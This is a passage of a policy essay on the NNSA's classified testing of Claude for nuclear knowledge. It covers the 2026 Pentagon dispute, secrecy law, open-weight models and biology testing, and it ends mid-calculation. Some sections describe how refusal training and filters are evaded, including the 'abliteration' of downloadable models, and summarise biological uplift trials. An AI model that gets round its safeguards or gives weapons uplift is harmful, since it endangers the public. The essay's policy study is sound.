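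The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon formally did so on March 5. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on a government system. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have ended the nuclear testing even if DOE had wanted to continue, because NNSA relied on Amazon's cloud to run Claude, and Amazon also sells to the military.

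The formal notice seems to have been narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Amazon could probably have argued the same about a DOE project, though a project is harder to describe as non-defense work when the agency running it maintains the nuclear stockpile.

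Agencies reacted differently. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude within hours, and its staff lost conversations and code, according to The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026). On March 17, a DOE spokesperson said the department was still reviewing its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. NNSA had said the same in early March. Many agencies had received no formal guidance beyond the President's social media post, so DOE may have been waiting for some.

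### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because the Pentagon had based its designation on two different statutes. The results so far point in opposite directions, but the ruling that went against Anthropic matters less to NNSA:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Consequence for NNSA's testing |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | The President orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. | On a literal reading it has to stop, possibly after six months. |
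| March 26 | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the order and one of the two designations. | NNSA may test Claude but does not have to. |
| June 5 | The President tells agencies to end certain national security contracts. | DOE may need a waiver. |
| August 27 | The same judge permanently blocks that designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors. | Amazon can host Claude for NNSA without that threat. |
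| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation. | No direct effect, since it covers Pentagon systems and NNSA belongs to DOE. |

In the August decision, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and could not state a basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. The appeals court split two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is the kind of risk the law covers.

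Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one.

The majority's reasoning has little bearing on testing models for nuclear knowledge. A commander needs to know that a tool will work when he calls on it, whereas a tester is trying to find out how the tool behaves, including when it refuses. Even if a court strikes down a ban on working with a company, the government does not have to test its model. The March injunction left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* noted, and DOE was presumably just as free to decline to test Claude.

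### Whether the testing stopped

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the testing stopped, continued or resumed after February 27, and nothing else published since then settles the question. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published earlier that month, described the partnership in the present tense.

NNSA probably at least paused testing. The President's order made no exception for it, and an official who kept a banned product running in a Top Secret system during a departmental review would have taken a personal risk. NNSA had less reason to hold back after the injunction, and the White House later tried to repair relations with the company. But a voluntary project can easily lapse after an interruption, especially if the staff have moved to other work.

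Work on the classifier had probably finished by then. When Anthropic announced a research partnership with DOE in December 2025, it listed jointly developing the classifier among its "past projects" with the department. So the dispute more likely affected the testing of new models and any updates to the risk indicators.

Even a short interruption could have come at a bad time. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April. In June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. There is no public evidence that NNSA tested any of the three. The June system card has no nuclear section, but in it Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced groups significant help with chemical and biological weapons. That is a good reason to test whether it could do the same for nuclear weapons, although it is not evidence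 that it could.

### Testing a model and using it

The President's order was about the use of Claude, which the government used for much more than NNSA's tests. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had access to it, as did Lawrence Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. Through the December partnership, which was part of the Genesis Mission, Anthropic hoped to give DOE researchers Claude, engineers to help them, and software connecting Claude to scientific instruments, potentially at all 17 national laboratories.

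NNSA also uses AI for its own engineering. In June 2026, the agency announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle it developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing under the Genesis Mission (NNSA, 2026). The agency's ability to design hardware with AI is not evidence of whether a commercial model would help a terrorist.

A laboratory that loses Claude can switch to another company's model and continue its research, though switching is a nuisance, as staff at Health and Human Services found. Testing has no such substitute, because a test of ChatGPT provides very little information about Claude's knowledge, and the public can keep using Claude whatever the government does. If officials think a company is untrustworthy, they have a reason to stop depending on its model but a stronger reason to test it, and the February order did not distinguish between the two activities.

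The White House had a better rule by June. In NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's instructions on testing, the President told agencies to terminate contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the government depends on. The President did not name Anthropic, but it is the obvious candidate.

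Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible reasons. They must report each exception in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days and cannot delegate this. DOE could use an exception to keep testing Claude even if it had to stop using Claude for everything else. It is not publicly known whether DOE has asked for one.

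It may not need one. The instruction applies to contracts, so a purely voluntary partnership might fall outside it, although Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026) describes it as covering "agreements". The instruction also covers subcontractors, so it could apply if Claude reaches NNSA through Amazon's contract.

### The new framework and the June export controls

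While the nuclear programme's position was uncertain, the White House was setting up a separate one for cybersecurity. On June 2 the President signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the programme covers.

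The order gives no role to DOE or NNSA by name. The White House told the responsible agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate", so NNSA could contribute, but there is no sign that it does. A model that was excellent at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for the framework. The strongest models tend to be good at both, though, and a copy the government already has for a cyber test would be easier to pass on to NNSA. The agencies would need the developer's agreement to do that, since the order requires confidentiality protections and limits on use.

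NSPM-11 also gives NSA a leading role. The President asked the Pentagon, acting through NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI in national security. The Secretary of Energy will help plan computing facilities and a "test range" for AI, but has no role in writing those methods. This is a considerable change from 2024, when the White House made NNSA responsible for building a nuclear testing capability.

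The framework was voluntary, but within ten days the government showed it could also act without consent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary on June 11 to warn that users might get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and the models were available again on July 1.

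Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline*. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. The order does not require companies to do anything, and the framework was not due until August, so it is hard to see how a company could have violated it. The episode suggests that Anthropic thought "voluntary" implied less of an obligation than the White House did.

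The export controls need not have interrupted nuclear testing. People with Q clearances are almost always American citizens, so a rule against foreign nationals would not have kept NNSA's testers from using a copy of the model. Anthropic also could not have remotely switched off a copy on an isolated network. Holding its own copies gives the agency some protection from sudden decisions, but only for models it already has.

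### Who else takes part

In early August a White House official said the cyber tests were final but did not explain how the government would measure the models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes safety measures agreed in secret and reports that lawmakers called the approach "ad-hoc".

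Later that month, NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Keeping the test questions secret, as NNSA does, would be reasonable, but withholding the list of participants is harder to justify because outsiders then cannot tell which models are untested.

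Anthropic appears to be the only developer to have announced that NNSA tests its models for nuclear knowledge in a classified system. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an agreement that gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, but this is a different kind of testing. The Pentagon agreed to use products from eight companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified networks. Those companies have probably already done much of the engineering needed for nuclear tests, but NNSA would still need its own permission to use their models and a system approved for Restricted Data.

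The only company publicly known to have submitted its models for classified nuclear testing is also the one the Pentagon has excluded from its systems. Other companies may conclude that cooperating on safety won't protect them in a dispute about something else.

### Agreement, contract or law

NNSA's access currently seems to rest on a voluntary agreement rather than a procurement contract or a statute. The only contract with Anthropic in the government's public spending database is an $18,960 award from the State Department, according to the Congressional Research Service. The database omits classified contracts, and a payment to Amazon would not appear under Anthropic's name, so there may be a contract that outsiders cannot see.

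| Basis | If the President bans the company | If the company wants to leave | If officials lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Testing stops when the agency obeys. | Testing stops. | Testing lapses, probably unnoticed. |
| Procurement contract | The agency can terminate the contract, perhaps at some cost. | The company has to perform until the contract ends. | The agency lets the contract expire. |
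| Statute requiring tests | Testing continues, unless a court or Congress says otherwise. | The company still has to submit its models. | The agency still has to test but may do it badly. |

Voluntary agreements let testing start without waiting for legislation. NNSA was testing Claude within about two months of agreeing to work with Anthropic, while Congress has yet to decide who should test AI models. Such agreements can also bring cooperation that is hard to compel, such as the classifier Anthropic's staff built though no law required it. But they cannot keep testing going once either side is unwilling.

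A contract would mainly protect NNSA against Anthropic, but in 2026 the threat to access came from the government. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, did not keep Claude in the Pentagon's systems. A contract can also draw testing into a dispute over how the government may use a model. In March the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, proposed a clause allowing the government to use any AI system it buys for "any lawful Government purpose". Anthropic had just refused similar terms from the Pentagon. If a testing contract included that clause, NNSA's copy of Claude would no longer be limited to testing.

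A legal duty would have protected access best in February, but it has to come from Congress. The Biden White House used a presidential memorandum to tell NNSA to test AI models, and President Trump cancelled it with another, which he could not have done to a statute. The duty would also have to apply to both sides, requiring companies to provide their models and NNSA to test them, because either requirement is useless without the other.

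In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up an evaluation programme in DOE. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before releasing one, and those that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions other proposals, including one that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft on transparency and security testing. It also points out that under the voluntary framework a developer can decline a review, or the review can be too short to find a problem.

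The main objection to compulsory testing is that it would give the government another way to punish a company. If NNSA could block a release without ever publishing its reasons, an administration angry with Anthropic could hold up a model for months, cite a classified finding, and leave the company with nothing it could show its customers. This is plausible after a year in which a judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic. Some analysts also considered the Commerce Department's process for lifting its June export controls opaque.

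A law could avoid most of this by separating the duty to submit a model from the power to block its release. The company would hand over the model by a fixed date, NNSA would have 30 days to test it, and the company could then release it whatever the result. NNSA would report its findings to the company and to its congressional oversight committees. If the agency found something dangerous, the government could still use export controls or ask a court to intervene, and would have to defend the decision there. A blocking power inside the testing programme would be faster in an emergency, but the events of June suggest that the government can already act quickly.

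In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu raises a related worry about the cyber framework, that NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She proposes bringing in government-funded research centres that do not depend on AI companies for money. A compulsory nuclear programme would need similar centres even more, because a company forced to submit its model could not protest against a bad test by leaving.

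### A sturdier voluntary agreement

Until Congress acts, NNSA and Anthropic could make their agreement harder to break by accident. They could write a document that covers only testing and is separate from any sale, so that cancelling a laboratory's subscription would not affect testing. DOE could prepare a waiver for testing in advance instead of applying for one during a crisis.

The agreement could also let NNSA keep each copy for a fixed period, say a year, after either side withdraws. Anthropic might dislike leaving its weights with a government it was suing, but it could insist that NNSA use the copy only for testing and delete it on a set date. A year would be long enough to finish a test and write up the findings, though this term would not give NNSA access to the next model.

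The agency should keep its questions, transcripts and grading methods in a form that works with any company's model. NNSA could then put the same questions to a competitor's model if it lost access to Claude on the classified system. A short public notice whenever testing starts or stops would take almost no effort and reveal no nuclear information. It would also have shown what happened to the testing after February 27.

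## Is it the questions or the model that must be secret?

NNSA keeps its questions, the correct answers and the grades in a classified environment, while Anthropic sells the model to the public. The argument for treating them differently is that the test contains secrets and the model, as far as outsiders know, does not. People without clearances collected the text Claude learned from, so in principle it should contain no classified information.

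The government could have treated the model as the secret instead. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals classified information". If Claude's weights met that definition, Anthropic could keep them only on approved computers and let only cleared staff handle them. Ordinary sales would end, as would outside research on the model's other traits, such as its honesty or hacking ability. The export controls of June 2026 had some of the same effect, because Anthropic responded by turning off two models for every customer.

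Classified technology can sometimes be used commercially. Australian scientists developed the SILEX laser process in 1992, according to *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of it, as recorded in the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*. The owners did not contest the decision, according to Secrecy News (2001), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, FAS reported. But an enrichment plant's customers buy uranium and don't need to see how the process works. Anthropic's customers buy text on any subject they choose, so it would be much harder to sell Claude while keeping its contents secret.

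### Five conditions

Keeping the test secret and the model public works well only if:

- the law already defines what is secret;
- the government has expertise that is rare elsewhere;
- the model can go into a classified system without becoming secret itself;
- the testers can turn their findings into something that people without clearances can use;
- outside researchers lose little by not seeing the test.

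The government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns or controls, according to FAS. The Atomic Energy Act is an exception, and its definition of Restricted Data applies whether a fact came from a laboratory or a chatbot. Testers also have DOE's classification guides and trained reviewers. If a model produces something that no guide covers, the Office of Classification has 90 days to decide whether it is classified, and until then everyone must protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data. The Biden White House allowed only 30 days for a first evaluation of a new model, so NNSA could have finished a test on time without knowing which of its findings were classified.

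The expertise condition clearly holds for nuclear weapons. OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, even though it would benefit if its own tests were sufficient. Some experts do work outside the government. One of GPT-4's pre-release testers specialized in verifying nuclear warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). But a company cannot solve the problem by hiring retired weapons scientists, because they are generally still bound to secrecy after they leave the job.

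Claude stayed on sale while NNSA tested it, and the digital rights group EFF points out that the government also relied on Anthropic's models in its classified systems for years. The government's copy of a model is rather like a published textbook in a weapons laboratory. The laboratory has to lock up the notes its scientists write in the margins, but shops can go on selling the book.

The comparison would no longer hold if NNSA found that Claude reliably stated a secret fact. The same weights run on commercial servers, so officials would then know that a product on sale "contains or reveals" classified information. The model can therefore stay public without legal difficulty only as long as the tests find nothing classified, and outsiders do not know what the tests have found.

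NNSA's risk indicators are good evidence that testers can turn secret findings into something usable. DOE's rules recommend a similar method for documents. When informing the public is important, the writer should put the classified material in a separate addendum, which leaves the rest open.

A large collection of unclassified facts can itself be classified if its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. A reviewer therefore had to consider the whole list of indicators as well as each item on it. The list may become harder for NNSA to share as it improves, because adding ten individually harmless indicators could make it complete enough to show what the agency knows.

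Outside researchers would probably not have seen the questions even if they had been unclassified. OpenAI and the experts whom the Bulletin contacted did not disclose details of the GPT-4 tests either, although one expert, who studied the risk of unintentional conflict between countries, described spending about ten hours with the model. Anyone can still study Claude's behavior on other subjects.

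Researchers can't see the questions or tell whether the testers were thorough, and secrecy law is a poor excuse for the latter. DOE's rules prohibit classifying nuclear information to conceal inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. NNSA may have other reasons to withhold the number of testers or the test dates, but those facts would rarely qualify as nuclear secrets.

The born-secret rule also discourages outsiders from testing models' nuclear knowledge themselves. If a university researcher got a suspiciously good answer from Claude, nobody with access to the facts could tell her whether it was right, and she might unknowingly have Restricted Data on her laptop. The commercial model is open to study in general, but much less so on this subject. The present arrangement meets this condition least well of the five.

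### When a model works out the secret

Keeping the questions secret while leaving the model public is hardest to defend if the model can produce Restricted Data from public sources. At least on a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, that information would be classified from the moment the model wrote it, even if nothing had leaked.

The closest precedent is the 1979 case about *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, based the article on public material and interviews with scientists and DOE employees. The magazine sent it to DOE for an accuracy check. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

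In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the government argued that it could censor even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous enough. Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He found that Morland's article contained vital concepts that were not public, so he did not have to decide whether a compilation of purely public facts could be secret. But he thought the court should also consider Morland's skill in recognizing what was relevant, combining it and asking the right questions. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and develop a bomb faster.

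People often use language models to find relevant information and put it together. If Warren was right, a correct and comprehensive account from a chatbot would raise roughly the same problem as Morland's article, even if the chatbot drew only on public sources.

A later ruling in the same case is more helpful to AI companies. The magazine asked the court to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. Two government reports had been on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years after officials declassified them by mistake, and other publications had since printed some of the ideas. Warren refused in June, holding that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain. He also saw a "marked difference" between specifying the key concepts and mentioning many that might or might not be relevant. He cited an appeals court's view that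 a reporter's guess is very different from a statement by an official who is in a position to know.

By that standard, a model that offers ten ideas, one of them right, has only speculated. The sensitive step is when someone with official knowledge identifies the right one, as NNSA does when it grades an answer. This seems to be the best legal argument for keeping the questions and grades secret while leaving the model public. But it depends on the model being unreliable. If Claude gave the right account nearly every time, its users wouldn't need an official to identify it.

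*The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, after the government dropped the case. Neither ruling binds other courts, but Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides guidance for later classification disputes.

### Compilation and the model's weights

DOE's current rules include a version of the government's argument about synthesis. An authorized reviewer may classify a statement because it combines unclassified facts in a specific way, which the rules call association. The list of risk indicators falls under the broader idea of compilation, in which many harmless items become sensitive as a collection.

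If a user asks Claude how several published results fit together, the model selects and arranges them to answer that question. An AI agent that searches for documents can do the same with material that was never in its training data. In that case, the sensitive information first appears in the conversation, so the output might be secret even if nothing in the weights is.

The idea of a classified compilation fits the model's weights less well than it fits the questions. The developer of a general model trains it on an enormous amount of text, but doesn't select or arrange that text to explain nuclear weapons. Classifying the weights as a compilation would also classify the parts of the model that help with cooking and tax returns, because the rules don't let anyone mark individual portions of a compilation as secret or open.

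Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, argue that a model with public weights might itself be born secret if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from it, or that only the weights responsible for that information might be. If the developer can stop the model from communicating the secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. This distinction makes practical sense, but it is hard to find in the statute, because the definition of Restricted Data does not depend on whether a model has a filter. Singling out the responsible weights would also be difficult, because knowledge is spread throughout a model.

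If a court did accept their distinction, how a safeguard works would matter a great deal. The nuclear classifier flags conversations instead of blocking answers, so it would do little to show that the company can prevent disclosure. Refusal training and blocking filters would be better evidence, although people sometimes get round both.

### What the law leaves open

No court appears to have decided whether an AI model's outputs or weights can be Restricted Data, and DOE does not seem to have published guidance. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability when a model puts together nuclear secrets from public sources, but that estimate seems too confident, partly because of how DOE classifies private information.

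If NNSA's copy of Claude generates an answer, the government presumably controls the information, and its reviewers can classify it in the usual way. The same answer generated on Anthropic's servers looks like privately generated information, so the decision to classify it would belong to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. In the *Progressive* case, DOE's director of classification and an assistant secretary made that judgment. DOE adopted the stricter procedure in 1998, after public interest groups criticized the idea of private Restricted Data.

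The Secretary must also announce such a decision in the Federal Register. The notice need not give details, but even a vague one about a chatbot would prompt people to look for the secret, so the government would have a strong reason to ask the company quietly for a better filter instead. There are few precedents. According to FAS, DOE officials recalled one other case besides SILEX, also involving lasers and isotopes, and a former official thought that some laser fusion technology from a private company had been classified in the 1970s.

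Producing Restricted Data is also not a crime in itself. The Act punishes people who communicate it intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the country or to benefit a foreign one. Zhang and Henderson think a court might infer the required state of mind from a company's own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in this area.

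That reading would discourage companies from testing their models and publishing their worries, because a company that did so would have more "reason to believe" than one that never tested. Anthropic could reply that it showed concern about the danger by inviting NNSA in and building safeguards. NNSA usually gives the company only summary results, which may also protect it, because Anthropic does not know which answers, if any, were correct. DOE could remove much of this risk by promising not to use a company's cooperation with testing as evidence of intent.

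It is also unclear how far free speech law protects AI models and their output. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), AI policy researchers Alex Mark and Aaron Scher review the case law. They expect courts to protect text that people use a model to write, but not the model's weights, and note that the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or the output of language models is speech. Judges have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In 2008, for example, a district court refused to dismiss an indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the defendant's argument that code is speech.

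Mark and Scher also conclude that no agency currently has the authority to classify AI research in general. They see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent that Congress could follow. For now, an official who wanted to classify a model under the Act would have to point to the nuclear information in it, not just to how powerful the model is.

Export controls on military technology also depend on the content of information, not on who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. The testers, helped by an export-control expert, asked straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the information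 was accurate, so the tests are better evidence that export controls may cover model outputs than that those outputs are dangerous.

The article argues that the company running a closed model is probably the exporter. The exception for public information may not apply if the model has synthesized something new, and a private answer to one user is not publication. The article also found that the responsible agencies had issued no authoritative guidance. Models already on sale may therefore be producing legally controlled information. The testers withheld the categories they had used, so their questions stayed secret without being classified, while the models remained public.

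The uncertainty could also affect state law. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may override state rules on disclosing nuclear information. They were discussing an earlier California bill that would have made developers liable for certain harms. A company might try the same argument against SB 53, the law that keeps nuclear risk in Anthropic's compliance framework. The argument would be weaker there, because describing how a company manages a risk interferes little with federal control of secrets.

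### Radiological knowledge

NNSA tests for both nuclear and radiological risk, but secrecy law is much less useful for radiological information because most of it probably falls outside Restricted Data. DOE's rules also prohibit using the nuclear classification categories to withhold information that concerns only public health, worker safety or the environment. Much of what doctors and emergency services need to know about contamination has to be public.

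Under an executive order, the government can still classify some radiological information, such as intelligence about a terrorist group's plans, but only if it owns or controls that information. If a private researcher found that a chatbot gave worrying advice about an ordinary radioactive source, the finding would probably not be classified.

Radiological expertise is also more widely available. Hospitals, universities and regulators employ people who understand radiation, many of whom have never had a security clearance. OpenAI used outside specialists for its radiological questions, and their lack of access to weapons secrets was probably less of a handicap there than on nuclear design. NNSA still knows more about malicious use, but it does not have the near-monopoly on radiological expertise that it has on nuclear weapons expertise.

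Radiological devices are easier to build than nuclear weapons, so leaving tests of radiological knowledge entirely to NNSA seems a mistake. Anthropic's decision to run no radiological evaluations of its own makes less sense than its decision to leave nuclear weapons to the government. Companies could run unclassified tests with outside experts, publish overall results and keep the detailed questions private, as the Law Reform Institute did. NNSA could then use its classified testing for scenarios that depend on intelligence or on the security of particular sites.

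### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. These models are easier to test because NNSA can download them, move them into a classified system and test them without the developer's permission. NNSA would keep its copies even if a dispute like the one with Anthropic arose.

NNSA can do less with the result. Anthropic can run a classifier on Claude because customers' conversations pass through its computers. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot make everyone who downloads them run a classifier, and users can also change the model itself. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), the website Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models in 2026 that had been altered to remove refusals by a method called abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. New tools let people without specialist training make these changes. The figures show that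 a developer cannot rely on a model to keep refusing once its weights are published, but they do not measure the models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, and many of the models may be variants of the same originals.

A secret test is therefore useful mainly before the developer releases the weights. If NNSA found a problem then, the developer could delay publication, offer the model only through its own servers, or try to leave certain material out of the training data. The last option is difficult because the developer may not know which publications matter, and DOE considered a list of such publications from the Nth Country Experiment too sensitive to release.

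Once a model's weights are published, there are few good options. Zhang and Henderson warn that nobody can take back weights that contain Restricted Data. The law firm Paul, Weiss similarly noted of the June 2026 export controls that action after release may not succeed, particularly with open-source models. Officials could declare the weights classified, but that would tell everyone which model to download. Saying nothing might be safer, but the public would not know about the problem. Websites that host models could run a classifier when people use the models there, but someone with a private copy could avoid it.

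Keeping the questions secret and the model public still lets NNSA find out what these models know, but it no longer gives the developer a reliable way to act on the results. Congress could require a test before publication. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept an approval system with fair procedures, but it would need clear authority from Congress and much faster rulemaking than agencies usually manage.

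### Other countries

Claude is sold in many countries whose governments do not get NNSA's results. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits exchanging Restricted Data with other nations unless another part of the Act authorizes it. Some exchange does take place, since DOE's rules refer to Restricted Data that the United States has passed to other countries. But a government without an exchange arrangement has to trust the American test, run its own, or go without one. NNSA might be able to give allies the risk indicators, because it wrote them for people outside the classified system. An ally could use them to test a model's safeguards, but it still would not know what NNSA had learned about the model.

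## Applying the same arrangement to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the nuclear classifier that the partnership behind it "can be replicated in other national security domains". Axios had reported in 2024 that the nuclear pilot could lead to similar partnerships with other agencies. Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are the obvious candidates.

Another agency could copy the secrecy, the working procedure, or both. Secrecy suits nuclear weapons because the subject mostly meets the five conditions, which include a law that defines the secrets and outsiders who lose little by not seeing the test. Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity each fail to meet some of these conditions. The working procedure, in which an agency describes the warning signs and checks the labels, depends on them much less.

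### Which agency tests what

In NSM-25, the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, the Biden White House divided the testing by field:

| Field | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, through NNSA | DOE, through NNSA |
| Cybersecurity | Commerce Department | NSA |
| Biology and chemistry | Commerce Department | None yet. DOE, Homeland Security and Commerce had to draw up a plan. |

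NSA and DOE had 120 days to work on classified testing in their fields. For biology and chemistry, the White House asked only for a roadmap by May 2025 and, by July, a pilot project at DOE with facilities for classified tests. It also told Homeland Security to help assess whether proposed tests were feasible. Officials evidently had a much vaguer idea of what a classified biology test would involve. Neither the roadmap nor any results from the pilot seem to be public.

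According to the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University, the memorandum required the roadmap to cover safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the tests as "offensive capability development". NNSA hardly has this problem, because the United States openly maintains nuclear weapons. But the United States has joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. If government scientists spent months in a secret facility trying to get an AI model to design a pathogen, other countries might suspect a weapons programme, and the secrecy would make the suspicion hard to dispel.

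A month after the memorandum, the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce to coordinate the agencies. The institute was the Commerce Department's AI testing body, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* gives the taskforce's name as Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. Its first members were the Defense Department (including NSA), DOE and ten of its laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, and Homeland Security (including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They planned to develop test methods and run red-teaming exercises together.

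The taskforce continued after the change of president. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to chair the taskforce, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the capabilities CAISI assesses for national security as cyber, chemical and biological. The list did not include nuclear capabilities, which matches the 2024 division of responsibilities.

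The taskforce's status is less clear since June, when President Trump replaced the memorandum. Nobody seems to have announced its end, and the agencies could continue it by agreement. But the White House now has its own AI task force, which does not include CISA, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts warned that without CISA the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators.

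CAISI has also moved closer to NNSA's way of working. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A month later the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). If that is right, outsiders may now learn as little about the government's biology tests as about its nuclear ones.

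### Biology

Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so the government can classify its own intelligence and defence research but not a university's discovery. Most of the dangerous knowledge is in open journals. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals withhold details of experiments on bird flu, but it later changed its position, and both papers appeared in 2012.

Most of the experts also work outside government, in universities, hospitals and companies, so an AI developer can hire them. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used biological defence specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte, tests from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. It published several pages of results, compared with one paragraph on the nuclear testing in an earlier card.

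One test consists of multiple-choice questions on virology, some with images. Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. The human baseline makes this score much easier to interpret than OpenAI's 70 percent for o1 on nuclear questions. But the test no longer distinguishes well between a worrying model and a harmless one, because several earlier Claude models had also scored more than twice the expert average. Also, someone who can answer questions about viruses may still fail in a laboratory.

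Anthropic therefore ran trials with people too. In one, five teams of three worked on a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported that the model gave them moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic does not mention any comparison teams working without the model, so the uplift seems to be the participants' own estimate.

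Another exercise had the defensive goal of protecting a crop from an invented disease. Six biologists, three of them experts on plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with a language model specialist for 16 hours. Two of the teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant disease experts. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

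Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take both of the top two places one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

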